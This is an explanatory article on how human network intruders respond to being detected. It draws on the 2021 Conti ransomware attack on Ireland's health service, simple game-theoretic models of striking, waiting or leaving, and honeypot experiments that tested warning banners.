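# How intruders behave once they are noticed: speeding up, covering tracks, destroying systems or leaving

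## What does it mean for an intruder to be noticed?

An intruder is a person, group or program that acts inside a computer system without permission. The term covers criminals who break in from abroad and employees who misuse accounts their employer gave them. Most intruders have some time to work before the system's owners find out. Security firms call the time from entry to detection the dwell time. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) found a median of three days in a review of 661 cases, mostly from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

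An intruder that learns it has been discovered can hurry, hide the evidence, destroy the system, leave, or try to stay. Defenders have to consider these possible responses before they act. Official US guidance warns that a tip-off, meaning any sign that leads an intruder to infer that somebody has noticed it, can lead to ransomware.

### One intrusion, step by step

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. In May 2021 a criminal group used ransomware called Conti against Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, includes a timeline that traces the intruder's actions almost day by day. The techniques were well known and not especially stealthy, so the case is fairly typical, though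 the victim was unusually large.

On 18 March a member of staff opened a malicious Excel file sent by email, and it infected one workstation. At this stage an intruder can read, copy or delete whatever that user can open. That may include a mailbox full of other people's correspondence, but the organisation would keep running.

The next step is to establish a foothold. On 23 March the intruder installed a mechanism that would let it back in after the machine restarted, though this added nothing to the damage it could do. The order of the steps varies, and Secureworks' *Phases of a Post-Intrusion Ransomware Attack* puts this one after the spread to other machines. Often a different gang takes over at about this point. Investigators attributed the entry and the later ransomware in Ireland to two separate groups, a division of labour that PwC describes as common. The handover used to leave defenders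 some time, but Mandiant found that the median gap between one group's entry and the next group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Investigators found no significant activity in the HSE's network from 1 April to 6 May. On 7 May, the intruder began to use highly privileged accounts, which administrators use to manage other people's machines. This step matters most for the damage an intruder can do. Such accounts make it possible to disable antivirus software, delete backups and deploy ransomware across a network, according to *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the 2025 ransomware cases that Mandiant handled. Intruders go after these accounts early. Sophos measured a median of 3.4 hours before an intruder first tried to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds an organisation's accounts and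 permissions. These attempts may fail, but a ransomware crew may well have the means for a broad attack long before it has finished preparing one.

Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. Between 8 and 12 May the intruder entered the systems of seven hospitals, helped by the network's lack of internal barriers. The intruder eventually compromised 180 systems across eight organisations. Each newly compromised machine was one more that a sudden attack could hit and that defenders would have to clean.

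On 12 and 13 May the intruder browsed folders, packed files into archives and visited a file-sharing site. Copying data out of a victim's network is called exfiltration. Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected data theft in about 77% of the 2025 ransomware intrusions, up from 57% the year before. Some criminals now steal data and extort the victim without encrypting anything. Sadayappan told CyberScoop that such incidents grew from around 2% of financially motivated cases in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025. Defenders cannot reverse exfiltration, and paying the criminals does not reliably help. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) found that the standard advice that criminals delete stolen data after payment was wrong.

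A careful crew targets the backups before encrypting anything, because a victim that can restore its files has less reason to pay. Mandiant describes intruders who map where an organisation stores its backups and then systematically delete them. This does harm even if the intruder never encrypts a file, because the next disk failure or administrator's mistake could cause permanent data loss. In Ireland, the encryption reached some of the HSE's online backups, and the HSE copied data to offline tape only periodically.

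The ransomware ran at about one in the morning on Friday 14 May and encrypted at least 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. Managers switched off all HSE systems and disconnected the health network from the internet, which ended the intruder's access. Staff went back to pen and paper. Six days later the attackers posted a link to a working decryption tool, but recovery still took more than four months. PwC judged that without the tool, the HSE would very likely have lost some data permanently.

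Nevada's state government fared better in a smaller case. It discovered a ransomware attack in August 2025, about three months after an employee downloaded malicious software by mistake. Residents could not get driver's licences and employers could not run background checks on new staff, Newsday reported. The state refused to pay, restored its services in 28 days and recovered about 90% of the affected data, according to a press release from the governor's office, *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025).

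The Irish intruder did far less damage than it could have. According to PwC, it could, for example, have targeted medical devices, destroyed data at scale, used ransomware that spread by itself, or encrypted cloud systems such as the one for COVID-19 vaccinations. The danger of provoking an intruder is that it may use its access to do more damage than it had planned.

### Detection, response and realisation

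The discovery of an intruder can involve three separate events: the defenders detect the intruder, they do something the intruder could see, and the intruder realises that they know. Weeks can separate these events, and some may never happen, but accounts of an incident often give a single date for the discovery.

An intruder counts as noticed only when the defenders know about the intrusion, and an unread alert is not enough. On 31 March the HSE's antivirus software flagged two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, on the workstation where the intrusion had begun. The software was in a monitoring mode and blocked nothing, and nobody opened an investigation. On 10 May one hospital asked its security supplier about similar alerts, and the supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. Another hospital, which PwC calls Hospital A, recognised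 an attack on 12 May and told the HSE that evening. The HSE looked into it and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source of the trouble, so that day it still had not noticed the intruder that Hospital A had noticed on the network they shared.

Hospital A began taking visible action, also on 12 May, by setting new passwords for 4,500 accounts and changing its firewall. On 13 May the Department of Health, alerted by its own supplier, started installing stronger security software on most of its machines. The HSE, still unaware of what it was dealing with, scanned two servers on 12 May, and its security team asked for servers to be restarted the next day. The intruder could have learned from any of these steps that it had been noticed.

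PwC's timeline gives the order of events but doesn't show whether the intruders took the password resets as a sign that they had been noticed. The ransomware ran within two days of the resets, which might suggest that the intruders hurried in response, but intruders who had noticed nothing could have left the same record. They had been working at full speed since 7 May, five days before anybody reset a password, and were already collecting files, which usually comes shortly before encryption. The hour of the attack isn't proof either, since Sophos found that 88% of ransomware attacks start outside business hours, with a slight peak on Thursdays and Fridays.

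Detection by itself does not affect an intruder. Defenders can limit what the intruder is able to do by closing accounts or cutting connections, but the intruder changes what it tries to do only if it believes somebody has noticed it. It may believe this when nobody has, or fail to realize that somebody has. For example, it may interpret a routine maintenance restart as the start of a hunt. Antivirus software at Hospital A deleted malware from several machines on 11 May, but an intruder that sees such deletions every week may not take them as a sign that it has been noticed.

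Dwell time is measured only up to detection, so it can't show whether the intruder ever realised they had been noticed. Mandiant found that in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from the intruder, typically through a ransom note. Encryption in those cases can hardly have been a reaction to the victim's discovery, because the victim had not discovered anything yet, though an intruder who wrongly suspected discovery might still have hurried. Only the remaining cases, in which staff or outsiders spotted the intrusion first, could include attacks provoked by discovery, and even there evidence is needed that the intruder knew.

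### Who the intruders are and what they stand to lose

Extortionists want money. Financially motivated groups made up 41% of the clusters of activity that Mandiant observed in 2025, down from 55% a year earlier. If defenders remove extortionists before they have stolen or encrypted anything, they lose the expected ransom and the work, and perhaps the purchase price, that went into the access. They seldom lose much more, since many other victims are available. Partial success is also worth something to them. Sophos found ransomware groups that had failed to encrypt a victim's files but had already stolen the data.

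State spies want information, usually a continuing supply of it. They accounted for 16% of Mandiant's clusters, twice the share of the year before, and the median dwell time in espionage cases was 122 days. Intrusions using the stealthy backdoor BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. If defenders discover a spy, the spy loses the source and may also lose its methods, because the victim can tell others what to look for. The government behind the spy may also have to answer for the operation. Damaging systems on the way out would yield no intelligence and would draw attention to everything the spy had done.

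State saboteurs want the ability to do damage, sometimes immediately and sometimes at a later date chosen by their government. Their characteristic tool is the wiper, software that permanently destroys data. A saboteur who is discovered may lose an attack that they have prepared but not yet carried out. A saboteur who is waiting can be very hard to tell from a spy, because both quietly maintain access that took effort to get. Defenders may therefore have to guess how an intruder will react before they know which kind they have.

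Insiders have legitimate access or obtained it by deceit. They include resentful administrators and North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. The median dwell time for these IT workers in Mandiant's cases was 122 days. Insiders who are discovered can lose their salaries. Unlike a criminal on another continent, an ordinary employee also has a name and address that the employer knows, so discovery can end in arrest. If the employer knows about all of an insider's accounts, it may be able to close them within a minute.

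### Five reactions

An intruder that believes somebody has noticed it can respond in five ways, and it can combine them.

- It can speed up. An early strike is an attack that the intruder launches before its preparations are complete, because it fears losing access. Had the Irish crew encrypted what it could reach on 8 May, that would have been one.
- It can cover its tracks by deleting or falsifying evidence such as logs, files and timestamps. Ransomware crews routinely clear logs as part of the job, as Sadayappan and colleagues describe, so a missing log is no proof that the intruder felt watched.
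- It can destroy. A destructive exit is damage that an intruder does to systems or data when it is losing its access or expects to. It may have arranged the damage in advance with a dead man's switch, a mechanism that goes off automatically when the intruder loses access or contact.
- It can leave, with or without whatever it has already copied.
- It can dig in, by going quiet or by adding hidden ways back so that it survives the clean-up.

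Defenders distinguish containment from eviction. Containment cuts an intruder off from further systems and actions, while eviction removes all of its access, including hidden ways back in. A defender who mistakes containment for eviction may face the same intruder again a month later.

### The question

Discovery may cut an attack short, or it may provoke damage that would not otherwise have happened. Cases in Ireland offer some support for the first possibility. Hospital A and the Department of Health both acted on what they had detected. The hospital escaped encryption, though the intruder had already gone through some of its files, and the department's new software stopped the ransomware on the great majority of its systems. PwC concluded that a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption there.

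To judge whether discovery provoked an intruder into doing harm, we have to compare what it did with what it would have done if left alone. A ransomware crew plans from the start to encrypt the victim's files. If it learns it has been noticed and encrypts them a week early, when it can reach only half the network, the victim may lose less than if nobody had noticed. A spy that wipes a server before leaving, by contrast, does harm that was never part of the plan. We can't make this comparison from a single incident, because we see only what the intruder did after it was noticed. Researchers can get closer with honeypots, which are computers they leave open to attack so they can study whoever breaks in. They can show a warning to some intruders and not to others, then compare how the two groups behave.

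## Why would a noticed intruder strike, hide, wait or leave?

An intruder that suspects discovery has to weigh what it can steal or destroy now against what it might gain by waiting. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Let V be the value to the intruder of finishing its plan, such as the ransom a crew expects after encrypting a whole network. Let r be the share of the plan that is ready now, s the chance that a strike begun now succeeds before defenders stop it, q the chance that defenders evict the intruder before it finishes if it waits, and k the value of leaving with its tools and anonymity intact. Striking now is then worth s × r × V, waiting is worth (1 − q) × V, and leaving is worth k.

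With V = 100, r = 0.4 and k = 15, the options compare as follows.

| Situation | q | s | Strike | Wait | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | **90** | 15 |
| Noticed | 0.9 | 0.5 | **20** | 10 | 15 |
| Noticed, faster containment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | **15** |

Striking is worth 20 in both of the first two rows, so being noticed doesn't make it more attractive. It becomes the best option in the second row because waiting has lost most of its value. Faster containment then takes away the value of striking too, so the intruder's best option is to leave.

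An intruder may lose access even if no one has noticed it, so q starts at 0.1. According to *The 4th in the 5th* (2017), an analysis by the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future, the usual cause of such a loss is ordinary change in the network. For example, an administrator may replace a machine without copying the intruder's hidden software to the new one.

Striking beats waiting when q is greater than 1 − s × r, which is 0.8 here, and beats leaving when s is greater than k ÷ (r × V), which is 0.375. Containment therefore doesn't have to be perfect to deter this intruder from striking. The choice also depends on how much of the plan is ready. With only a tenth ready, a strike is worth 5 and the noticed intruder leaves. With nine tenths ready, a strike is worth 45, and the intruder will strike if it thinks the risk of eviction is above 55%.

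Hiding can make waiting safer. If going quiet and deleting logs cut q from 0.9 to 0.7, waiting would be worth 30 and would beat striking, as long as the effort and delay reduced that value by less than 10. Hiding also protects k, because anonymity is part of what an intruder keeps by leaving. Recorded Future notes that a criminal hacker in the US must stay unidentified for at least five years to outlast the time limit on prosecution, while hackers who work for a state are seldom punished. Criminals may therefore have more reason than state hackers to delete evidence before they leave.

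Leaving can also be more useful to an intruder than it looks, because the intruder may come back. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a survey of the field, describes a 2017 argument by Horák and colleagues against evicting an attacker as soon as it is detected. They argue that the attacker then starts again undetected, knowing something about how the defenders detect intrusions.

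### What the numbers leave out

The formula leaves out revenge and panic as reasons to strike. A dismissed administrator might accept a personal loss to hurt a former employer. *Deception by Design* (2015), a game-theoretic study of fake systems set out as traps, includes a warning about "malicious" attackers who accept a small extra loss to inflict a large one. A frightened intruder may hit whatever is in reach without comparing its options.

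Suppose a successful strike would also wipe the records that identify the intruder, which is worth E to them. The strike is then worth s × (r × V + E). In the case with fast containment, striking beats leaving only if E exceeds 110, which is more than the whole original plan was worth. E might be that high for an intruder who fears prison.

An employee whom the company has already identified keeps almost nothing by leaving, so k is close to zero. If the company is also certain to close the employee's accounts within the hour, waiting is worth nothing, and even a strike worth 4 is the best option. Faster containment gives such a person no reason to leave, though it still reduces the harm they can do.

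The most important omission for defenders is how far the victim's loss can exceed the intruder's gain. A strike worth 4 to a criminal can cause the victim a loss thousands of times as large. Ireland's health service, for example, needed months to recover even with the attackers' own decryption tool. Defenders who make a strike unprofitable for the intruder may still suffer badly if it goes ahead.

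### Acting on belief

An intruder can't look up q, so it has to guess from what it sees. Bayes' rule gives the guess a careful intruder would make. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that defenders have noticed it. It then sees a sign, such as a forced password reset, that appears 60% of the time when they have and 10% of the time when they haven't.

Suppose defenders have noticed 50 of 1,000 intruders in this position. The sign is seen by 30 of those 50 and by 95 of the 950 unnoticed intruders. Defenders have therefore noticed 30 of the 125 intruders who see the sign, or 24%. An intruder's belief that it has been noticed rises to about 65% after a second independent sign of the same strength, and to about 92% after a third.

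We can put these beliefs into the decision model. Suppose q is 0.9 for a noticed intruder and 0.1 for an unnoticed one. After two signs, an intruder believes there is a 65% chance it has been noticed, which makes q about 0.62 and waiting worth about 38. If 40% of its plan is ready, a strike is worth 20, so it keeps waiting until the third sign. If 80% is ready, a strike is worth 40, so it attacks after two signs. But about 35% of intruders who see two signs have not been noticed, so false alarms can trigger real strikes.

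The figures depend heavily on how often the sign appears in ordinary use. If password resets happened half the time anyway, one of them would raise the belief from 5% to only about 6%. Real signs are also rarely independent. One software update may cause a restart, a new login screen and a burst of scanning on the same afternoon, and an intruder who counts these as three separate warnings will be far too confident that it has been noticed.

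Models of attackers often include this kind of updating. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019) models an attacker who watches the defender's actions, revises its belief about which type of defender it faces, and uses that belief to decide whether and when to be aggressive.

The intruder's choice depends as much on what they suspect as on how strongly they suspect it. Suspecting eviction raises q, but suspecting a trap lowers V, because the files may be fake. A lower V makes both striking and waiting less attractive, so leaving should become the best choice. In *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020), the modelled data thief leaves once it has reason to think somebody is deceiving it. In *Deception by Design*, when about half the systems are traps, an attacker who cannot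 tell them from real ones should withdraw from all of them, but an attacker with some ability to tell them apart should not.

There is less evidence that a false belief alone changes behaviour. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) studied 123 professional red-teamers, who attack networks for a living to test them. The experimenters warned some of them that there might be deception on the network, whether or not it contained decoys. Some of those warned on a network without decoys blamed their failures on deception, but the group's measured behaviour did not differ significantly from that of an unwarned group. The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy to reinforce suspicion. The warning was also about deception rather than discovery, so the result is only indirect evidence of how an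 intruder who fears eviction would behave.

### Use it or lose it

An intruder who is ready to act may also wait, because a better occasion might come. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for a government that has a "resource", meaning a way to exploit a particular weakness in a particular target's computers. The resource might be an insider or a zero-day, which is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

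Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period, say a year later, if it is used now. Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work then if it is not used now. The owner knows the current stakes, s, but knows only how likely various future stakes are. The best policy is to use the resource whenever the stakes reach a chosen threshold, T. Here s no longer means a chance of success, and V now means the value of the resource.

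Write a for the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, G(T) for the average gain when they do, and w for the discount on gains that come a period later. If the owner uses the resource, it collects G(T) and keeps a future worth wSV. If it holds back, it keeps a future worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives

V = a × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − a) × wPV.

Moving every term with V to the left and dividing gives the value equation in the paper:

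V = a × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + a × w(P − S)].

Using the resource now brings s + wSV, and saving it brings wPV, so the owner should use it when s is at least w(P − S)V. This threshold is the future value that using it now puts at risk. Low persistence favours early use because, as persistence falls towards the level of stealth, P − S and V both shrink, and smaller stakes are enough to justify using the resource.

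In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence.

| Persistence | Value if used at any stakes | Value if used only at 4 or more | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.66 | 2.68 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 5.11 | 4.74 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 7.69 | 4 |

Discovery can push persistence close to zero, since defenders who know about a way in will usually close it. The intruder then has little to save by waiting and should use the access at almost any stakes. This is the "use it or lose it" argument. A related Cold War paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), examined whether two rational players could reason their way into attacking because each feared what the other feared. Similarly, defenders who fear an early strike can rush to evict the intruder, which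 gives the intruder more reason to strike.

The model suits a state saboteur, who has finished its work and is waiting for a crisis, better than a ransomware crew. The crew waits because it isn't ready, and its stakes are much the same every week. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that criminals with constant stakes should use what they have as soon as possible and for as long as possible. The model also assumes that the resource works whenever its owner uses it, so it leaves out the chance that defenders contain the attack. In the simpler model, that chance made leaving the best choice.

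Their case studies give the theory modest support. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four zero-days, any of which somebody might have found and patched. Axelrod and Iliev infer that its persistence was low, and its makers did apparently use it as soon as they could. China's 2010 halt to exports of rare-earth minerals, an economic analogy, doesn't fit the theory. China had a lasting advantage that it could use only once, and used it in a dispute over a detained fishing captain. The theory's inputs are also estimates made after the outcome was known. Axelrod and Iliev can explain everyday Chinese espionage by low persistence or by high stealth, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

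Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, argue that the model defines the stakes too vaguely to measure and should make tomorrow's stakes depend on today's. They also object that it has no explicit term for losses, such as the diplomatic damage when a victim finds out, and so may encourage governments to attack "early and often". In the simplest version of their own model, where gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should use the weapon at once if the expected total is positive, and otherwise never.

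In a further version, they let the gains rise and fall at random. When they applied it to Chinese espionage with small swings in the gains, immediate use was almost never the best choice, even when they cut persistence from 0.8 to 0.2. Early use gives losses longer to accumulate, which can outweigh the risk that the weapon will stop working before it is used. However, they chose the best moment in each simulated run with hindsight, which no real attacker has. An intruder that defenders have already exposed may also have fewer of these losses left to fear. But a saboteur who strikes in peacetime could start a war, and in that case it would be better, once noticed, to give up the access than to use it.

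Persistence may be falling. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev put it close to 1 for browser flaws, because other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of them within three years. They expected more searching to lower persistence and lead attackers to use the flaws they held sooner. Language models now speed up both the search for flaws and the building of tools to exploit them, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) includes data on 3,549 flaws and exploits in which the median time from public disclosure to first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025–2026. The zero is partly due to rounding to whole days. These data measure how quickly attackers act once a flaw is public, not how long a secret flaw stays secret.

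### Do intruders really calculate like this?

Many intruders probably don't respond consistently to being noticed. In a study by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, on networks that contained decoys, red-teamers who knew there might be deception touched a decoy after 11.7 minutes on average, compared with 20.6 minutes for those who didn't. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think participants went looking for the deception. They also saw decoys make some people more cautious and others more reckless. Nobody in the study risked arrest, which may have made participants more willing to be reckless.

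Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, had 61 people attack a simulated company. To provoke poor decisions, they planted lures for some of them, such as fake administrator accounts, that played on known biases. In the two groups they compared most closely, people who faced lures aimed about 50% of their commands at machines on the real attack path, compared with 68% for those who didn't. The lures also seemed to reduce how far people got, but that result only just reached statistical significance, and most participants never got past the second of twelve stages. The researchers hypothesise that time pressure, frustration and fatigue make attackers more prone to such errors. If so, realising they have been noticed might worsen an intruder's judgement just as the decision becomes important.

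People with the same information may also choose differently. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, studied 33 of the same participants and found that appetite for risk and a habit of reflection predicted which techniques they used, while level of expertise did not. The sample is small for the number of relationships they tested. Still, a cautious person and a risk-taker would probably differ in when they stopped waiting and struck.

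A formal model can also simply predict the wrong behavior. In *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021) built a game in which attackers think there is a 10% chance that a system is a trap. The game's solution was to always attack, but many visitors to the researchers' honeypots logged in and issued no commands. Some intruders may also not decide how to respond at all. Recorded Future describes advanced attackers who rehearse on a copy of the target's network and script the whole operation, and a script may run to the end whatever the defenders do.

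The calculation is still useful. Extortionists work for money and can learn from experience which choices are profitable, so they may come close to the model's answer without calculating it. The model is a much weaker guide to what one frightened or angry person will do on a given night.

### When is an early strike good news?

If an intruder strikes early, defenders gain only if the intruder would otherwise have done more harm, so the judgment depends on which alternative the strike is compared with.

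Suppose an extortionist's finished attack would cost the victim 1,000, and the damage grows in proportion to the share of the plan that is ready. If nobody had noticed the intruder, it would have had a 90% chance of finishing, for an expected loss of 900. If it realizes it has been noticed and strikes early, with 40% of the plan ready and a 50% chance of success, the expected loss is 200, far less than if the defenders had missed the intrusion. But if the defenders could have prepared in secret and evicted the intruder with a 90% chance of success, the expected loss would have been 100, so alerting the intruder doubled it.

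The proportion could also be too high or too low. A crew may do little lasting harm if it strikes before finding the backups, but it may do most of its damage early if it starts by deleting them.

Suppose instead that the intruder is a spy who would only have copied files, costing the victim 150 in total and breaking nothing. If a tip-off leads the spy to wipe servers, at an expected cost of 200, the victim is worse off even if nothing had been copied yet, because the wiping costs more than all the copying would have. However, a spy who strikes early is more likely to rush to copy whatever is within reach, and then the victim may lose fewer files than it would have over another year. Discovery also hurts the spy after the theft because, as Recorded Future points out, a victim that learns which secrets are gone can change its plans, making the stolen information less valuable.

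The saboteur waiting for a crisis is the hardest to judge. By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, it would have held its attack until the stakes were high enough, which might have happened during a war, when the damage would be worst, or never. If being noticed forces it to strike in peacetime, the victim suffers a certain but probably smaller disaster instead of a possible larger one. Whether that is better for the victim depends on how likely the crisis was, which its security team cannot know.

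## What do experiments on real intruders show?

Since 2011, researchers have let real intruders into thousands of honeypots and shown warnings to a random selection of them. Almost all of this work comes from a group around the criminologist David Maimon, then at the University of Maryland. Warned intruders tended to leave somewhat sooner, but they came back about as often as unwarned ones. The experiments offer no good evidence that a warning leads intruders to attack earlier or destroy more. But the warnings were mild, the machines had little value, and the intruders could keep using them for weeks.

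### Restrictive deterrence

Most of these researchers started from sociologist Jack Gibbs's 1975 distinction between absolute and restrictive deterrence. Absolute deterrence means that fear of punishment keeps somebody from committing a crime at all. Restrictive deterrence means that they still offend, but less often, less seriously or in a way that makes them harder to catch. *Surveillance in Cyberspace* (Remrey, 2016) gives the example of an offender who wears a mask. Similarly, *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) describes car thieves who choose cars that people are less likely to recognise.

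Everyone in the honeypot experiments had already broken in, so the researchers looked for restraint after the break-in. A warned intruder might leave earlier, type fewer commands, or check who is watching first. Deterrence theory gives no reason to expect an early strike, because an offender who fears punishment should do less. Smith (2017), in *Who Are You?*, sets out the competing view that a warning spurs on some hackers because they enjoy the challenge of avoiding detection.

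The honeypots sat on university networks and looked like ordinary Linux computers. They rejected every password until the intruder had made a set number of guesses, between 150 and 200 in some of the experiments, and then accepted one. The researchers randomly assigned each intruder a machine with or without a warning. In most of the experiments, intruders could then use the machine for 30 days while hidden software recorded their keystrokes. After that, the researchers blocked the intruders and wiped the machine.

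### Shorter visits

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments. The first recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. The banner prohibited unauthorised use, mentioned criminal and civil penalties, and warned that the university might pass evidence to the police. It significantly shortened the intrusions but didn't end them immediately or make them less frequent.

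CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives more detail on the smaller experiment. The banner made no significant difference to the number of intrusions that ended immediately, which the researchers defined as within five seconds. It did not keep intruders away either. CrimeSolutions lists 520 intrusions on the 42 machines with the banner and 451 on the 44 without it, a slightly lower total than the paper's abstract gives.

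Howell and colleagues later wrote that the banner increased the rate at which first intrusions ended, which is probably the same finding in other words. Maimon's team used a Cox regression, which estimates how likely an intrusion still in progress is to end in the next moment. If, to use invented numbers, that chance rose from 10% to 15% a minute, the average intrusion would shrink from ten minutes to just under seven. Intrusions can therefore end at a higher rate overall even if no more of them end in the first five seconds.

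The banner had only a small effect on how long intruders stayed, according to CrimeSolutions, which rates warning banners as "Ineffective" because they didn't stop intruders from using the machines. Maimon and colleagues found that the banner shortened repeat visits less on machines with fast internet connections. An intruder who wants a machine for its connection loses more by leaving a fast one. However, CrimeSolutions reports no significant difference between system configurations, so the effect of connection speed is uncertain.

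A shorter visit could mean that the intruder gave up or that it hurried through its task, and we can't tell which from duration alone.

### What warned intruders typed

*The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested how a banner announcing continuous surveillance affected intruders' use of commands. Over seven months in 2013, intruders broke into 660 computers, about half of which displayed the banner. It made no significant difference to whether intruders typed anything on their first visit, but it did reduce typing during longer first visits. The researchers call this "modest support" for restrictive deterrence.

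The result for longer visits deserves less weight. The banner may have changed how long intruders stayed, so the warned and unwarned intruders who stayed longer may have differed in other ways, despite the random assignment.

A longer run of the same kind of experiment found very little. Sobesto (2015), in *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior*, recorded 39,580 sessions from the five most common countries of origin over 31 months, a period that includes Wilson's. Only 3,259 sessions contained any keystrokes, 1,618 on machines with the surveillance banner and 1,641 on machines without it.

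The content of a warning message may affect how intruders behave. Jones (2014), in *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages*, compared a moral appeal, a legal warning and an ambiguous threat. The moral appeal generally made intruders less likely to type commands and reduced the number they typed. Howell and colleagues write that the other two messages increased the use of commands, but Jones's abstract reports no significant difference between those messages and no message. The abstract recommends that system administrators use moral appeals, but a single experiment is limited support for that advice.

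Howell and colleagues reanalyzed Jones's data, which came from 295 honeypots at a Chinese university, to see whether warned intruders checked their surroundings sooner. They used the 478 break-ins in which the intruder typed at least one command. The first command gathered information about the machine in 61% of cases without a message, 56% with the moral appeal, and 62% with each threat. These differences could easily be due to chance. One of the 36 estimates in their regressions was statistically significant, but with that many tests one or two usually would be by chance. The sample also leaves out intruders who read a message and left without typing, who may have been the most cautious.

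Even without a warning, 40% of the intruders in this sample began by checking who else was logged in. If intruders do this routinely, a warning may not make them much more watchful.

### Intruders with administrator rights

*Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) found that intruders' response to a legal banner depended on how much control they had. The study analysed 553 intrusions on 502 computers, probably the same machines as in Maimon's larger experiment. The intruder had administrator rights in 415 of these and an ordinary account in the other 138. The banner made intruders with ordinary accounts less likely to explore the system or change file permissions, but had no such effect on those with administrator rights.

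The journal also published replies from other criminologists. In *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, Holt (2017) praises the method but concludes that the banner did not deter intruders. He notes that those with ordinary accounts typed fewer commands but carried on, and that those with administrator rights were more likely to change file permissions after seeing the banner. Intruders often change permissions to run a program they have just downloaded, so the increase might mean that they were continuing an attack. But Testa and colleagues report no effect in this group, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

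The researchers randomised the banner but not the privileges, which came from whichever account an intruder had broken into. The two privilege groups may therefore have differed in skill, purpose or the number of automated programs they included, so it's unclear whether greater privileges make intruders bolder. Steinmetz (2017), in *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research*, points out that network technology helps offenders hide their identity and location, which would make a threat of prosecution easy to ignore at any level of access.

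### Intruders told that somebody has detected them

A legal banner greets everyone who logs in, so it gives intruders little reason to think defenders have noticed them in particular. Smith tested a more specific warning, using 249 honeypots at a university in Israel from February to September 2015. Some of the honeypots showed intruders a series of messages that began with "Who are you?" and said that the defenders were tracking them. The messages displayed the intruder's internet address and recent activity, then asked the intruder to disconnect immediately.

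Smith recorded 60,449 sessions, divided almost equally between machines with and without the messages. The table gives the share of sessions that included each command.

| Command | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Show earlier commands | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| Show network settings | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| List files | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Download files | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Delete files | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| End a running program | 0.4% | 0.4% |

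The only significant difference was in looking up earlier commands. Smith suggests that the messages prompted intruders to find out where the messages were coming from. However, almost all of the increase came from machines that also held fake university records, where the figure was 15.1%, compared with 0.6% on machines with the messages but no records. The sessions came from only 1,429 internet addresses, so a few persistent intruders, or one script, could have produced most of the effect. Smith also writes that intruders used no command more than 200 times, which can't be right if the percentages are correct.

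Deleting files and ending programs are more direct signs of a destructive exit, and intruders who learned that somebody was tracking them did not do significantly more of either. But few sessions contained any commands, and repeat visitors dominated the data. When only the first session from each address is counted, intruders deleted files in about five of 335 sessions with the messages and ten of 1,094 without. Those numbers are too small to rule out a large effect. The uneven split between 335 and 1,094 is also hard to explain if intruders were assigned at random.

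The messages don't seem to have driven intruders away. Machines that displayed them recorded an average of 978 repeat addresses, compared with 856 on the others. Smith had expected the opposite, and suggests that intruders may not have taken the messages seriously or that automated programs kept returning.

### Did warned intruders attack sooner?

Some intruders used the honeypots to attack other computers, and Sobesto examined whether warnings affected those attacks. He classed an attack as destructive if it flooded an outside computer with enough traffic to risk knocking it offline. Unlike a destructive exit, such an attack harms an outside computer rather than the honeypot.

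In an experiment with 939 honeypots, 77% of the attacks from machines without a legal banner were floods, compared with 54% from machines with one. The banner may have restrained intruders, but the habits of a few intruders could also account for the difference, because 152 of the 245 attacks came from three machines.

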